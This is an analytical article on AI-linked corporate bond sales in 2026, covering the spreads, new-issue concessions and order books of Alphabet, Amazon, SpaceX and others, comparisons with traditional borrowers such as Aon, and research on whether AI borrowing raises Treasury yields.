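Alphabet, the parent of Google, came to the bond market two weeks after raising its forecast for 2026 capital spending to as much as $205 billion, more than double the 2025 figure. Its cash flow had also turned negative for the first time since its shares began trading in 2004. The higher forecast revived doubts about whether AI spending would pay off, and demand for the bonds that finance it weakened in July, according to a Bloomberg News report carried by Advisor Perspectives (2026). Demand recovered somewhat in early August. Brett Kozlowski, a portfolio manager at GW&K Investment Management, said that another large deal would test how far the recovery went.

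Cleary Gottlieb, Alphabet's law firm, listed the sale's ten tranches in *Alphabet in $25 Billion USD-Denominated Bonds Offering* (2026). Two- and three-year notes raised $4.5 billion, five-, seven- and ten-year bonds raised $10.5 billion, and 20-, 30- and 40-year bonds raised the remaining $10 billion. Fixed coupons ranged from 4.5% on the two-year notes to 5.45% on the ten-year bonds and 6.5% on the 40-year bonds.

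The underwriters initially proposed a spread of about 155 basis points on the forty-year tranche. Across the sale, the proposed spreads were up to 40 basis points wider than those on Alphabet's existing debt, a premium Bloomberg described as more generous than is typical for investment-grade bonds. Tony Trzcinka of Impax Asset Management said such deals had to offer larger concessions because investor demand was weakening.

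Orders then peaked at about $115 billion, or 4.6 times the amount on sale, and the underwriters cut the forty-year spread to 130 basis points. *Alphabet raises $25bn in bonds to fund its AI build-out* (Dina, 2026) reports that only sales by Oracle and Amazon had drawn more orders in 2026. The cover ratio was above the 4.1 average that Bloomberg calculated for that year's investment-grade sales up to March, published in Transport Topics' *Amazon Raises $37B From US Bond Sale That Could Hit $50B*. The cut of 25 basis points matched the average that Hotchkiss and colleagues found in ordinary sales. Neither number suggests that Alphabet had trouble selling the bonds, but the concession is a better guide to that.

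Estimates of the final concession differ. The forty-year tranche started at most 40 basis points above existing bonds, so the cut left a concession of no more than 15. BNY, however, put the concession on Alphabet's long bonds above 20 and ranked it and Amazon's in July as the most significant on any hyperscaler's long bonds in 2026.

Both figures could be right. BNY may have included the twenty- and thirty-year bonds, whose spreads may have tightened less, or compared the new bonds with older ones using prices from before the announcement. Even 15 basis points would be almost twice the top of the usual range for 2026. A concession of 20 basis points on the $10 billion of long bonds would cost Alphabet $20 million a year.

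News reports gave no spread for the thirty-year tranche, but the coupons allow an estimate. Underwriters normally price thirty- and forty-year bonds against the same thirty-year Treasury bond. The forty-year bonds had a coupon of 6.5% and a spread of 1.3 percentage points, which implies a Treasury yield of about 5.2%. The thirty-year coupon was 6.375%, so:

*thirty-year spread ≈ 6.375% − 5.2% = 1.175%, or about 118 basis points*

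Companies usually round a coupon down from the bond's yield, by up to an eighth of a percentage point. Either coupon could be rounded this way, so the true spread could be anywhere from about 105 to 130 basis points.

Alphabet also took the unusual step of telling investors, through its underwriters, that it planned to sell bonds in the US market twice a year. 第一财经's *Alphabet巨额债券发行吸引约1150亿美元认购需求* (2026) interpreted this as a likely attempt to calm worries about a flood of new technology bonds. The plan fits Alphabet's $20 billion sale in February 2026 and this one in August.

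The promise limits only how often Alphabet borrows in the United States. Less than two weeks later, the company raised A$5.5 billion ($3.9 billion) in its first Australian dollar sale, with a 6.9% coupon on the twenty-year bonds, as Reuters reported in Tuoi Tre News' *Alphabet raises $3.9 billion in inaugural Australian dollar bond* (2026). BNY put the yield at 6.98%, the highest Alphabet had paid on a bond. That yield partly reflects Australian interest rates, so it does not measure the AI premium. Investors who own Alphabet's debt in several currencies still had to plan for sales outside February and August.

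### Amazon's two dollar sales

Demand for a single company's bonds could change quickly, as it did for Amazon. On 10 March, when ten other investment-grade borrowers were also selling bonds, Amazon raised $37 billion in the US market. Investors ordered roughly $118 billion of the bonds, 3.2 times the amount on offer. IFR, a publication covering capital markets, called Amazon's financing the largest corporate bond sale ever.

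Amazon sold another $25 billion of bonds on 7 July. Bank of America called the sale a "surprise", and orders peaked at only 2.5 times the amount on offer, according to Fortune (2026). The sale was a third smaller than Amazon's in March, but orders fell by about half. Amazon offered 18 to 21 basis points of extra yield on its longest bonds, close to the concession of more than 20 basis points that BNY calculated.

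Many investors also left when the underwriters cut the spread. Amazon's order book shrank from a peak of $62 billion to about $41 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon launches $25B bond sale to fund AI infrastructure* (2026). This 34% drop was almost twice the average for ordinary sales. The final book was only 1.6 times the size of the sale, and BNY put the ratio as low as 1.4 for bonds of twenty years or longer. Even at its peak, Amazon's book was 2.5 times the size of the sale, well below Alphabet's peak of 4.6 times.

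The sale had eight tranches. Coupons were 5.3% at ten years, 6.1% at thirty and 6.25% at forty, according to Gibson Dunn (2026), the law firm that represented Amazon. The spreads are less well documented. Initial price talk on the forty-year tranche was about 145 basis points, according to an AI-generated summary by the Chinese financial site 金融界, *亚马逊年发债超千亿，250亿新债需求腰斩，全球AI债券规模达3350亿美元* (2026). If the final spread was about 120 basis points, as CTV News reported for Amazon's long-dated bonds, the underwriters cut the spread by about 25 basis points, as they did for Alphabet.

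Timing explains the cooler reception better than Amazon's credit quality does. Fitch rated the new notes AA- with a stable outlook, according to The DESK's *Amazon issues bumper debt offering*, and Amazon's second-quarter operating income rose 43% from a year earlier to $27.5 billion. BNY noted that the sale coincided with a slump in SpaceX's bonds and with the unwinding of positions at Situational Awareness, an investment firm. BNY also thought Amazon had hurt itself by borrowing more than the market expected.

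Transport Topics' *Latest Amazon bond demand cools after March debt sale* cites people familiar with the sale as saying that it completed Amazon's dollar funding for 2026 and that any further sales would be opportunistic. Like Alphabet's promise, this applied to only one currency. In September, Euronext reported, Amazon sold its first sterling bonds, raising £4.25 billion in four tranches. Orders fell only from around £12 billion to £10.65 billion as the underwriters tightened the price, leaving a final cover ratio of 2.5. The ratio for July's dollar sale was 1.6, which suggests that Amazon's problem then lay partly in the dollar market.

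### Nvidia and SpaceX in June

Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, sold $25 billion of bonds in seven parts in mid-June, its first bond sale since 2021. BNY found a concession of just 5 basis points on the long bonds, which would have been ordinary in March or April.

After the sale, the spread on the bonds due in 2046 had widened by 8 basis points by 26 June, and the spread on those due in 2056 by a similar amount, according to a Bloomberg News report carried by Advisor Perspectives (2026). Buyers had therefore lost more than they gained from the concession. But investors were not yet marking down every AI issuer's long-dated debt in late June, as spreads on the long-dated bonds Alphabet sold in February were narrower than at issue.

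SpaceX makes rockets, runs a satellite network and has a large AI business. It sold its first investment-grade bonds on 23 June, less than two weeks after listing its shares, to refinance a bridge loan (a short-term loan used until longer-term funding is available). Orders of about $89 billion allowed it to raise $25 billion instead of the $20 billion it first sought, according to Quartz (2026). The underwriters cut the proposed spread on the thirty-year tranche by about 25 basis points to 175, according to CCStartup's *SpaceX draws $89 billion in demand for its debut bond sale* (2026), which implies a starting spread of about 200.

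SpaceX had no older bonds of this kind, so its new-issue concession can't be calculated in the usual way, and its spread has to be compared with those of other companies. Its ten-year bonds paid a spread of 140 basis points, about 40 more than the average for debt in the BBB tier, according to Bloomberg figures in Treasury & Risk (2026). They also paid about 50 more than ten-year notes from Intel, a chipmaker with a similar rating. The Intel comparison is better because the maturities match. SpaceX pays about $5 million a year more on each $1 billion of ten-year debt than it would at Intel's spread.

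Even that was too little for the buyers, who within days had paper losses of about $305 million, or 1.2% of the sale, according to Connect CRE, a property news site. The spread on one shorter tranche, with a coupon of 5.35%, widened only from about 106 to 112 basis points, but the ten-year spread rose above 160. Market participants could not recall another large investment-grade sale that had weakened so fast.

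BNY later said SpaceX's spread had widened by nearly 100 basis points, to levels normally found on high-yield debt. It did not name the bond or the starting date, so this figure can't simply be added to the 140 basis points at issue. Bloomberg quoted an explanation only partly related to AI: SpaceX's shares had lost more than $600 billion in value since the launch, the company had enlarged the bond sale, and investors were unsure how to price such an unusual business.

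### Meta, Oracle and Broadcom

Meta's ratings are close to those of Alphabet and Amazon. Lon Erickson told Reuters that Meta and Alphabet both paid more than similarly rated companies, but his remark came without figures. Alphabet's August sale supports it. The forty-year tranche started at a spread of 155 basis points, and no tranche was more than 40 basis points above the company's existing debt, so Alphabet's comparable old bonds must already have had a spread of at least 115. There is no similar price evidence for Meta's bonds.

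The best-known Meta deal of the summer was a $12.5 billion bond sale in the last week of July to finance a Meta data centre in Texas. The issuer was a company linked to BlackRock, not Meta itself. Early demand was lacklustre, and the final spread was the same as the initial price talk, which Bloomberg said was rare for an investment-grade sale. This is a clear sign that demand was too weak for the underwriters to cut the spread, unless they had opened with an unusually low one.

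Investors in these bonds depend on the arrangements for one project, including whatever support Meta has agreed to give it. They may want extra yield for that complexity even if they trust Meta. The deal is therefore better evidence of demand for data-centre financing than of the cost of Meta's ordinary borrowing.

Oracle sold its bonds earlier, when demand was much stronger. It raised $25 billion in early 2026 as part of a plan to raise $50 billion from debt and shares, according to IFR. Orders exceeded the $115 billion that Alphabet later received, even though Oracle had a much lower rating. But spreads on Oracle's bonds widened soon after the sale, as they did on SpaceX's, according to VZ VermögensZentrum's *SpaceX bond sale weakens as traders 'scratching heads' over valuation*.

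Oracle is the clearest example of why these sales shouldn't be judged by their order books. It had one of the largest order books of the year, but Marty Fridson, who publishes the newsletter Income Securities Investor, wrote in September that trading in its debt had at times exemplified the problems of frequent borrowers. S&P cut Oracle's rating to BBB- in July, so any widening in its spreads after that may reflect the lower rating as well as the company's connection with AI.

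Broadcom, which designs AI chips and networking equipment, is one of the nine companies in Papai's estimate of the AI premium. That estimate is an average, so it doesn't show what Broadcom itself paid, and Reuters did not discuss Broadcom in September. Its figures are better left blank than filled in with the average.

### The sales compared

The table lists the sales by date. A dash marks a missing figure. Spreads and concessions are in basis points, and orders are peak totals.

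| Issuer and date | Rating | Size and maturities | Initial spread | Final spread | Concession | Orders | Later trading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle, early 2026 | BBB- (S&P, since 9 July) | $25bn | – | – | – | more than $115bn | Spreads widened soon after sale |
| Alphabet, February | AA- or better (S&P) | $20bn | – | – | – | – | Long bonds' spreads narrower by late June |
| Amazon, 10 March | AA- or better (S&P) | $37bn | – | – | – | about $118bn | – |
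| Nvidia, mid-June | – | $25bn, seven tranches, including 20 and 30 years | – | – | 5 on long bonds | – | 20-year spread 8 wider by 26 June |
| SpaceX, 23 June | BBB tier | $25bn, five tranches, up to 30 years | 30-year: about 200 | 10-year: 140; 30-year: 175 | None calculable | $89bn | 10-year spread above 160 within days |
| Amazon, 7 July | AA- (Fitch) | $25bn, eight tranches, 3 to 40 years | 40-year: about 145 | Long bonds: about 120 | 18 to 21 on longest bonds | $62bn | 10-year spread up to 7 wider within days |
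| Meta data centre, late July | – | $12.5bn | – | Same as initial | – | – | – |
| Alphabet, 6 August | AA- or better (S&P) | $25bn, ten tranches, 2 to 40 years | 40-year: 155 | 40-year: 130; 30-year: about 118 (estimate) | Above 20 on long bonds | $115bn | – |
| Meta, own bonds | AA- or better (S&P) | – | – | – | – | – | Wider than similarly rated peers |
| Broadcom | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |

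Coupons are available for several of the sales, but they are a poor substitute for the missing spreads because they also reflect Treasury yields, which were rising. Nvidia's thirty-year bonds had a coupon of 5.625% in June, Amazon's 6.1% in July and Alphabet's 6.375% in August. Alphabet's rate was 75 basis points above Nvidia's, which comes to about $34 million a year on the $4.5 billion it borrowed for thirty years. Alphabet's forty-year coupon was 25 basis points higher than Amazon's, while its initial price talk was only about 10 basis points higher. If the underwriters tightened both tranches equally, more than half of the increase between July and August was unrelated to either company's credit.

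### Did AA bonds pay BBB spreads?

Russell Brownback claims that some AI borrowers rated AA paid close to BBB spreads. The best test is to compare the spreads on Alphabet's thirty-year bonds with a BBB benchmark of the same maturity.

SpaceX's sale helps to estimate the spread on a thirty-year BBB bond. If Intel's ten-year notes had a spread about 50 basis points below SpaceX's 140, they were trading at about 90. SpaceX paid 35 basis points more for thirty years than for ten, and Microsoft paid 30 more in October. Adding 30 to 35 to Intel's ten-year spread gives a rough thirty-year BBB spread of 120 to 125. Adding the same amount to the BBB average of about 100 gives 130 to 135.

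Alphabet's estimated spread of 118 basis points was only about 2 to 17 points narrower than a BBB borrower's. Even at the low end of the estimate, 105, the gap would be at most 30. Brownback's claim looks right for Alphabet's long bonds and probably for Amazon's, for which analysts reported a spread of about 120. The claim remains untested for shorter maturities because the table has no spreads for AA companies at those maturities.

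Intel is an imperfect benchmark because it is a chip company, so its spread may reflect some of the same worries about AI. The figures also come from different months, but that probably matters less because average investment-grade spreads hardly moved over the summer. A thirty-year BBB bond from a utility or a food company would be a better comparison.

John Queen went further in Chief Investment Officer, claiming that bonds from "hyperscaler-type companies" rated AA or A were trading at BBB or even BB levels. The BBB part of his claim is plausible for the same reasons as Brownback's, and Bloomberg's analysis of single-A bonds gives it limited support.

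Nothing in the table supports the second half of Queen's claim. A BB bond should pay more than a BBB one, yet Alphabet's forty-year bonds came at 130 basis points, 45 below the thirty-year bonds of SpaceX, which is in the BBB tier. SpaceX is also the only company in the table whose bonds reportedly traded at high-yield levels, and it is not rated AA or A. Queen may have been thinking of bonds from data-centre projects backed by a highly rated company, since the phrase "hyperscaler-type" could include them. If so, the claim would have little bearing on what Alphabet or Amazon pays on its own debt.

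Brownback was also describing spreads on new deals, which include a concession, while Queen was describing how bonds traded. A 20-point concession could briefly push a new AA bond's spread to BBB levels before the bond recovered. But Alphabet's existing forty-year debt had a spread of at least about 110 points before the August sale, so the concession explains only a small part of why Alphabet's spread was close to those of BBB borrowers.

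### Rating, maturity, frequency or AI?

Ratings still mattered, as SpaceX had a lower rating than Alphabet and paid about 57 basis points more to borrow for thirty years. But ratings do not explain the premium, because SpaceX and Intel had similar ratings and their ten-year bonds priced about 50 basis points apart. Orders for Amazon's bonds also fell sharply between March and July, despite its high rating.

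AI issuers' long bonds appear to be the weakest. When SpaceX's bonds fell, the spread on its ten-year bonds moved by more than 20 basis points, compared with about 6 for the shorter 5.35% notes. Amazon's lowest cover ratio was on its bonds of twenty years or more. Hyperscalers account for about 4% of outstanding investment-grade debt but a third of new bonds of 30 years and longer, according to BNY's *Hyperscaler credit*. Other companies have been avoiding long bonds because they can wait.

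Alphabet may have paid a concession of 20 basis points because the market for long bonds was already crowded. The concession is not simply the extra yield investors normally require on longer bonds, because it compares bonds of the same maturity. Concessions on the five- and ten-year tranches would show whether crowding was the reason, but the published figures cover only long bonds.

Among the hyperscalers and Nvidia, the more frequent borrowers conceded more. Nvidia had been away from the market for five years and conceded 5 basis points. Amazon returned after four months and conceded about 20. Alphabet conceded a similar amount when it returned to the US market after six months, during which it had sold bonds in five other currencies. In *Alphabet leads August issuance race* (2026), The DESK counted $87.9 billion of Alphabet bonds since September 2025. Amazon's July sale also closely matches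 Nick Elfner's complaint about surprise sales soon after earlier ones.

Nvidia, the infrequent borrower, sold its bonds in mid-June, before SpaceX's slump and the July sell-off, while Amazon and Alphabet sold theirs during or after them. Three sales are too few to separate the effect of frequent borrowing from that of a worsening market. BNY acknowledged a similar problem with its own chart of order books, noting that the story might look quite different if Amazon had sold after Alphabet. SpaceX is also an exception to the pattern, since it paid the widest spread on its first sale.

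Dependence on AI, measured by how much a company earns from it, is an even worse explanation. Nvidia depends on AI spending far more than Alphabet, which has its advertising business, or Amazon, which has its retail business, yet it gave the smallest concession. Alphabet and Amazon both had large spending plans, about $200 billion each in 2026, while Nvidia sells to companies with such plans. Investors may have been charging companies for the bonds they expected them to sell next, which would also explain why Alphabet and Amazon both made promises about future bond sales.

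## How did traditional borrowers fare?

On 14 September 2026 the insurance broker Aon sold thirty-year bonds at a spread of 115 basis points over Treasuries, about what Alphabet had paid on thirty-year bonds in August. Aon had much lower ratings than Alphabet and was borrowing for a takeover that would add heavily to its debts. Some other traditional borrowers did less well. In August, for example, the life insurer Corebridge had paid a wider spread on ten-year bonds than Aon did on thirty-year bonds. All of them also paid the Treasury yield, which AI borrowing may have pushed up.

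### Aon's sale of 14 September

In August Aon had agreed to buy USI Insurance Services, another American broker, for $17 billion in cash, all of it borrowed. It sold $13.5 billion of bonds in seven tranches, with maturities from three to thirty years, according to Smith and Gambale's *Aon Raises $13.5 Billion From Bond Sale to Fund USI Takeover* (2026). Only Abbott Laboratories, a healthcare company, had sold more investment-grade bonds for a takeover in 2026, raising $20 billion in February.

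Investors ordered up to $65 billion of Aon's bonds, 4.8 times the amount on sale, and the thirty-year tranche drew the most demand. The underwriters first offered that tranche at a spread of about 150 basis points, then cut the spread to 115. The cut of about 35 basis points was 10 larger than the average that Hotchkiss and colleagues found in ordinary sales.

Buyers had good reasons to ask for more. On the day of the sale, Fitch placed Aon's debt on Rating Watch Negative, a warning that it might soon lower the rating. Fitch expected the takeover to increase Aon's credit risk materially for at least two years, with debt at roughly four times a measure of earnings until the end of 2027. Aon itself expected to keep its ratings, Baa2 from Moody's and A- from S&P. It planned no share buybacks in the near term so that it could pay down debt, according to secwatch.observer's automated summary of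 the company's filing (2026).

It was also a poor day for selling bonds. Borrowing costs rose as credit and stock markets reacted after the leaders of the biggest AI companies called for slower development of the technology. Oil prices had surged, and the Federal Reserve was due to announce its interest-rate decision two days later. The AI news may have helped Aon in one way, because the insurance broker's bonds gave investors a large new option with little direct connection to the sector.

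The thirty-year tranche may have been so popular partly because it was exempt from a buyback clause. If the takeover fell through, or was still incomplete on 1 December 2027, Aon would have to buy back all the other tranches at 101 cents on the dollar, which limited what their holders could gain. A failed takeover would have left Aon with much less debt, and its bonds would probably have risen in price. A fall of only 10 basis points in yield would lift a thirty-year bond by about 1.3%, more than the 1% premium in the buyback. Aon completed the purchase on 16 November and drew $4 billion of loans to help pay for it, as EconoTimes' *Aon Completes $17 Billion USI Deal to Expand U.S. Middle-Market Reach* (2026) reported.

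The scarcity of long bonds from companies other than the hyperscalers is probably a more important reason. Excluding hyperscalers, thirty-year bonds made up less than 10% of new investment-grade supply in the first five months of 2026, the lowest share in several years, according to Karoui's *AI Financing Needs Do Not Override Cyclical Drivers of Yield*. Insurers and pension funds that wanted long bonds but already owned plenty of Amazon and Alphabet debt had little else to buy.

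### How Aon's price compares with Alphabet's

| | Aon, 14 September | Alphabet, 6 August |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Baa2 (Moody's), A- (S&P) | AA- or better (S&P) |
| Size of sale | $13.5bn | $25bn |
| Peak orders | $65bn | $115bn |
| Cover ratio | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Longest tranche | 30 years | 40 years |
| Initial spread on longest tranche | 150 | 155 |
| Final spread on longest tranche | 115 | 130 |
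| 30-year spread | 115 | about 118 (estimate) |

The two companies' cover ratios are almost equal, so they drew similar demand relative to the size of their deals. Alphabet's thirty-year tranche alone had a cover ratio of 4.6, against an average of 2.98 for US investment-grade sales in 2026, according to TwentyFour Asset Management's *How hyperscaler issuance is reshaping the Treasury curve* (2026). Investors were keen to own Alphabet's bonds, but at a spread that a much lower-rated company could also get.

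The published spreads of 115 and 130 overstate the difference because Alphabet's longest bonds run for ten more years. When Alphabet sold bonds in February, its forty-year tranche had a spread of 95 basis points and its thirty-year tranche 83, according to MNI's *PIPELINE* (2026). If the gap of 12 basis points was the same in August, then:

*Alphabet's thirty-year spread = 130 − 12 = 118 basis points*

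The estimate from the coupons on the August bonds was the same, with a range of 105 to 130 basis points. If the gap between the two maturities were slightly larger, at 15 basis points, Alphabet's thirty-year spread would equal Aon's. The five weeks between the sales matter less, because the average investment-grade spread moved only about 1 basis point between mid-August and mid-October.

Borrowing at the same spread as Aon is a poor result for Alphabet, which S&P rates at least three steps higher. In February, Alphabet borrowed for thirty years at a spread of 83 basis points, 32 less than Aon paid in September. Its forty-year spread rose by 35 basis points over the next six months. More than half of that rise could be the concession on its August sale, which BNY put at more than 20 basis points for the long bonds. Without a concession of 20 basis points, Alphabet's thirty-year spread would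 have been about 98, below Aon's 115.

Aon's concession depends on where its older thirty-year bonds were trading, and those may well have weakened after it announced the takeover on 31 August. If they did, Aon could have paid only a small concession on the new bonds but still borrowed at a higher cost than a month earlier because of the takeover.

### What other companies paid

One well-received sale can't show how traditional borrowers fared in general, but broader figures from before and after September support Loren Moran's remark to Reuters that recent drug-company and insurance financings had needed little or no concession. Concessions were usually 4 to 8 basis points for most of 2026, and those outside AI averaged under 7 in early November. Banks and industrial companies probably didn't pay much more in the weeks between, when the large AI issuers were absent.

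Alphabet and Thermo Fisher, a laboratory equipment maker, sold bonds on the same day in February, which allows a closer comparison between an AI issuer and a traditional borrower. According to MNI, Alphabet's spread was 4 basis points narrower than Thermo Fisher's at five years, 9 narrower at seven and 7 narrower at ten. At twenty years, both spreads were 75 basis points. Alphabet therefore had little or no advantage on long bonds even before investors became more cautious in the summer.

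The nearest prices to Aon's sale come from two weekly lists of smaller bond sales that the bond-data company SOLVE (2026) published in the second half of August.

| Borrower | Business | Approximate maturity | Spread at issue, in basis points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interstate Power & Light | Electricity and gas | 5 years | 75 |
| Tractor Supply | Farm and garden shops | 5 years | 83 |
| Corebridge Financial | Life insurance and pensions | 10 years | 120 |
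| Avnet | Distribution of electronic parts | 5 years | 132 |
| Blackstone Private Credit Fund | Loans to private companies | 5 years | 205 |

None of the five was borrowing mainly to build data centres, yet their spreads differed by as much as 130 basis points. Blackstone's fund paid a wider spread on five-year bonds than SpaceX had paid on 30-year bonds in June. Corebridge's spread was 21 basis points wider than the average for BBB bonds in early September. The utility and the retailer paid much narrower spreads, though both were still above the 45 basis points that Microsoft paid on five-year bonds in October.

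Tractor Supply's sale is on SOLVE's list for the week to 28 August, and the other four are on the previous week's list. The later list also includes a ten-year bond from the travel company Booking, at 97 basis points over Treasuries. Booking's yield of 5.39% implies a ten-year Treasury yield of about 4.42%, while Corebridge's implies 4.73% a week earlier. The five-year Treasury yield implied by the two lists did not change, so Booking's figure may date from an earlier sale.

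The utility's pricing also helps to estimate Alphabet's spread over Treasuries. Interstate's yield of 5.12% and spread of 75 basis points imply a five-year Treasury yield of 4.37%. Alphabet's five-year notes had a coupon of 4.875%, according to Davis Polk's *Alphabet $25 billion notes offering*, and companies set coupons by rounding the yield down by up to an eighth of a point. If Treasury yields were similar when Alphabet sold its notes two weeks earlier, its five-year spread was roughly 50 to 63 basis points.

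That is clearly less than the utility paid, and at most 20 basis points more than Alphabet's own five-year spread in February. Alphabet's forty-year spread rose by 35 basis points over the same period. Alphabet could still borrow on short bonds like a company with a very high rating. Traditional borrowers with middling ratings matched its spreads mainly at thirty years, the maturity where Aon found its strongest demand.

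### The companies that low spreads left out

About $1 trillion of bonds had unusually wide spreads for their ratings, according to 李's *信用市场表面平静，1万亿美元“错位”正在水下蔓延*. This included the $580 billion of American bonds that Bloomberg found and about $400 billion in Europe.

Average spreads hid these differences. The European index had a spread of 79 basis points, almost the same as the American one, and both were close to their lowest levels in many years. Daily movements in spreads were also near a five-year low. But the amount of investment-grade debt with wider spreads than comparable junk bonds had been growing since the start of the summer.

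AI borrowing caused some of these gaps, but carmakers and insurers were paying more for other reasons. The wide spread on Corebridge's bonds is consistent with the worry about insurers' private loans. Aon is an insurance broker and doesn't have an insurer's large investment portfolio, so its good result is weak evidence of how investors regarded insurers.

Software companies are harder to classify. Many have borrowed nothing for data centres, so they count as traditional borrowers, yet they had to offer wider spreads because of the threat from AI.

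European companies also faced a risk from the French presidential election due in April 2027. Soren Willemann, a credit strategist at Barclays, cited it as an important reason to be cautious about French assets. Matthew Jackson, who manages investment-grade bonds at the fund company Robeco, said that sectors no longer shared a single credit cycle.

The heavy borrowing may also have helped some traditional borrowers. 李 reported that hyperscalers' growing share of the index had led some managers to reduce their concentration in those companies, which distorted prices elsewhere. A manager who sells Amazon's bonds but must stay in investment-grade debt will probably buy another company's bonds, which would narrow the spreads of companies like Aon. The split would then be partly due to investors avoiding hyperscalers, and not only to their greater trust in traditional borrowers.

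### Narrow spreads on top of high Treasury yields

A company with a narrow spread may still pay a high interest rate. According to TwentyFour Asset Management, the thirty-year Treasury yield was 5.25% in late summer, about 40 basis points higher than at the start of the year. Adding Aon's spread of 115 basis points gives a yield of roughly 6.4% on its thirty-year bonds. The rise in the Treasury yield adds about $4 million a year in interest on each $1 billion borrowed, regardless of the borrower's spread.

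High Treasury yields helped keep spreads narrow. BNY explained that investors accepted little extra yield for credit risk because the total yield on corporate bonds was attractive. Some of the demand came from abroad, where private investors bought a net $390 billion of US corporate bonds in the year to August, more than the $329 billion they put into Treasury notes and bonds, according to Axios' *Big Tech's borrowing binge gives Treasury bonds competition* (2026).

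But spreads did not narrow enough to protect companies when government yields rose. 李 reported that the average US investment-grade spread widened by 0.3 basis points in the global bond sell-off at the start of September. A company selling bonds that week therefore paid the whole increase in the Treasury yield. Property owners have the same problem, because insurers and debt funds use Treasury yields to price their loans, as GlobeSt's *AI bond boom is quietly raising CRE borrowing costs* (2026) pointed out.

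AI borrowing could raise Treasury yields by giving investors more long-term debt to hold. An insurer that buys a thirty-year Amazon bond may buy one fewer thirty-year Treasury, and the government then has to offer a higher yield to find another buyer. Some banks also sell Treasuries when they buy corporate bonds, to cancel out the interest-rate risk and keep only the spread, and this adds to the selling of government debt.

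Economists measure this pressure as duration supply, the amount of interest-rate risk that borrowers pass to investors. A dollar borrowed by an AI company usually adds more duration than a dollar borrowed by a bank, because banks often use swaps to exchange the fixed interest payments on their bonds for floating ones. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) explains that the bank takes back the bond's interest-rate risk through the swap, so its borrowing adds no duration overall.

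AI companies keep their fixed-rate debt fixed and use swaps to fix the rates on their floating-rate private loans. The Dallas Fed cited reports from market participants that these swaps may have added as much interest-rate risk in late 2025 as $50 billion of ten-year bonds. By comparison, the Treasury sold $540 billion of ten-year notes in a year, according to Kitco's *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026). Dallas Fed economist Srini Ramaswamy estimated that AI-related borrowing supplies about 15% as much duration as Treasury borrowing, BNN Bloomberg (2026) reported.

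### The AMRO study

The most direct test of the effect comes from AMRO, which monitors the economies of Southeast Asia, China, Japan and South Korea. Its economists Leilei Lu and Fan (Dora) Xia asked whether Treasury yields rose more on days when a hyperscaler announced a bond sale. According to Newsroom America's *AI Bond Boom Lifts US Treasury Yields, AMRO Analysis Finds* (2026), they used daily data from January 2023 to October 2026 and 14 sales by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. They left out two Microsoft bond exchanges and two announcements made on the same days as major economic data releases.

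Ten-year yields rose more on the 14 announcement days than on the rest, by an average of 3.8 basis points, and the gap was statistically significant. Lu and Xia then divided the rise in two ways to find its cause:

| Division of the ten-year yield | Part that rose | Part with no significant change |
|---|---|---|
| By inflation | Real yield, the return above inflation: 3.1 | Inflation that markets expect |
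| By time | Term premium, the extra return for holding a long bond instead of a series of short ones: 2.5 | Short-term interest rates that markets expect |

If AI spending had made investors fear inflation or higher Federal Reserve rates, the parts in the right-hand column would have moved. Lu and Xia concluded that investors wanted more compensation for holding additional long-term debt. The rise in real yields may also reflect the amount of investment that markets now expect the AI boom to need.

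The average of 3.8 is less precise than it looks because it rests on 14 days. Suppose that the ten-year yield typically moves by about 6 basis points a day for all sorts of reasons. The standard error of the average would then be:

*6 ÷ √14 ≈ 1.6 basis points*

The usual 95% range extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, so the true effect could be from roughly 1 to 7 basis points.

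Companies also choose when to sell, and they may prefer days when investors are confident. Money often moves out of Treasury bonds on such days anyway. Other companies tend to choose the same days. When Amazon raised $37 billion in March, ten other investment-grade borrowers were in the market. Comparing announcement days with all other days therefore attributes the effect of the other companies' sales to the hyperscalers too. But Lu and Xia noted that their estimate may be too low, because investors often expect a large sale before the company announces it.

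How long the effect lasts matters most to other borrowers. Lu and Xia described the effect of any one sale as modest and cited research from the Bank for International Settlements suggesting that it is short-lived. A brief effect would make sense if part of it came from banks and investors hedging on the day of a sale. The 14 increases together would have added about 53 basis points to the ten-year yield only if all of them had been permanent. Aon sold its bonds more than five weeks after Alphabet, so it may have paid nothing extra because of Alphabet's sale.

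### Reasons to doubt a large effect

Karoui argued that the role of AI borrowing in the rise of long-term Treasury yields had been "overstated". Between 27 February, just before the Iran conflict began, and 27 May, the ten-year yield rose by 51 basis points. A model by the economists Christensen and Rudebusch attributes 38 basis points to changes in expected short-term rates and 13 to the term premium. Even if AI borrowing had caused the entire increase in the term premium, it would explain only about a quarter of the rise in yields.

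That calculation ends in May, before the biggest summer sales. It also assumes that AI affects yields only through the term premium. An investment boom could lead markets to expect higher short-term rates too, because companies would be competing for more capital. Jonathan Hill of Barclays told Reuters that rising real yields and fairly steady inflation expectations were consistent with such a boom, as Kitco reported. AMRO's results give little support to the idea that AI raises yields through expected short-term rates, though they measure only single-day changes.

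By August, real yields across major economies had reached their highest level in more than a decade. Robertson's *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* linked this to bond sales by both AI companies and governments. Lu and Xia put the five hyperscalers' dollar borrowing in the first nine months of 2026 at about $160 billion, far less than the $800 billion of Treasury bonds and notes with maturities of ten years or more.

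TwentyFour Asset Management thinks AI borrowing adds to the pressure on long-term yields but is not its source. It gives more weight to federal deficits above 6% of GDP, persistent inflation, and Japanese investors, who need American bonds less now that they can earn attractive yields at home.

MSCI doubts the effect for a different reason, the spread premium on AI bonds. When spreads are very low, investors can treat bonds from the highest-rated AI issuers as near substitutes for Treasury bonds, so the two compete most directly. As AI spreads widen, the bonds look more like ordinary corporate debt and draw less money away from the government. If so, the premium means that AI issuers bear more of the cost of their own borrowing. MSCI accepts, however, that borrowing on this scale could still raise yields on every kind of debt.

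Data on what investors bought point to a small effect. The custodian bank BNY found that, among its clients, banks had cut their long-term Treasury holdings by 12% in 2026 and increased their investment-grade corporate bond holdings by 9%. Since April, thirty-year Treasury auctions had also ended at slightly higher yields than traders expected just beforehand. But investment managers had increased their Treasury holdings by more than half, from a lower base, and the ratio of bids to bonds offered at the auctions remained within its historical range.

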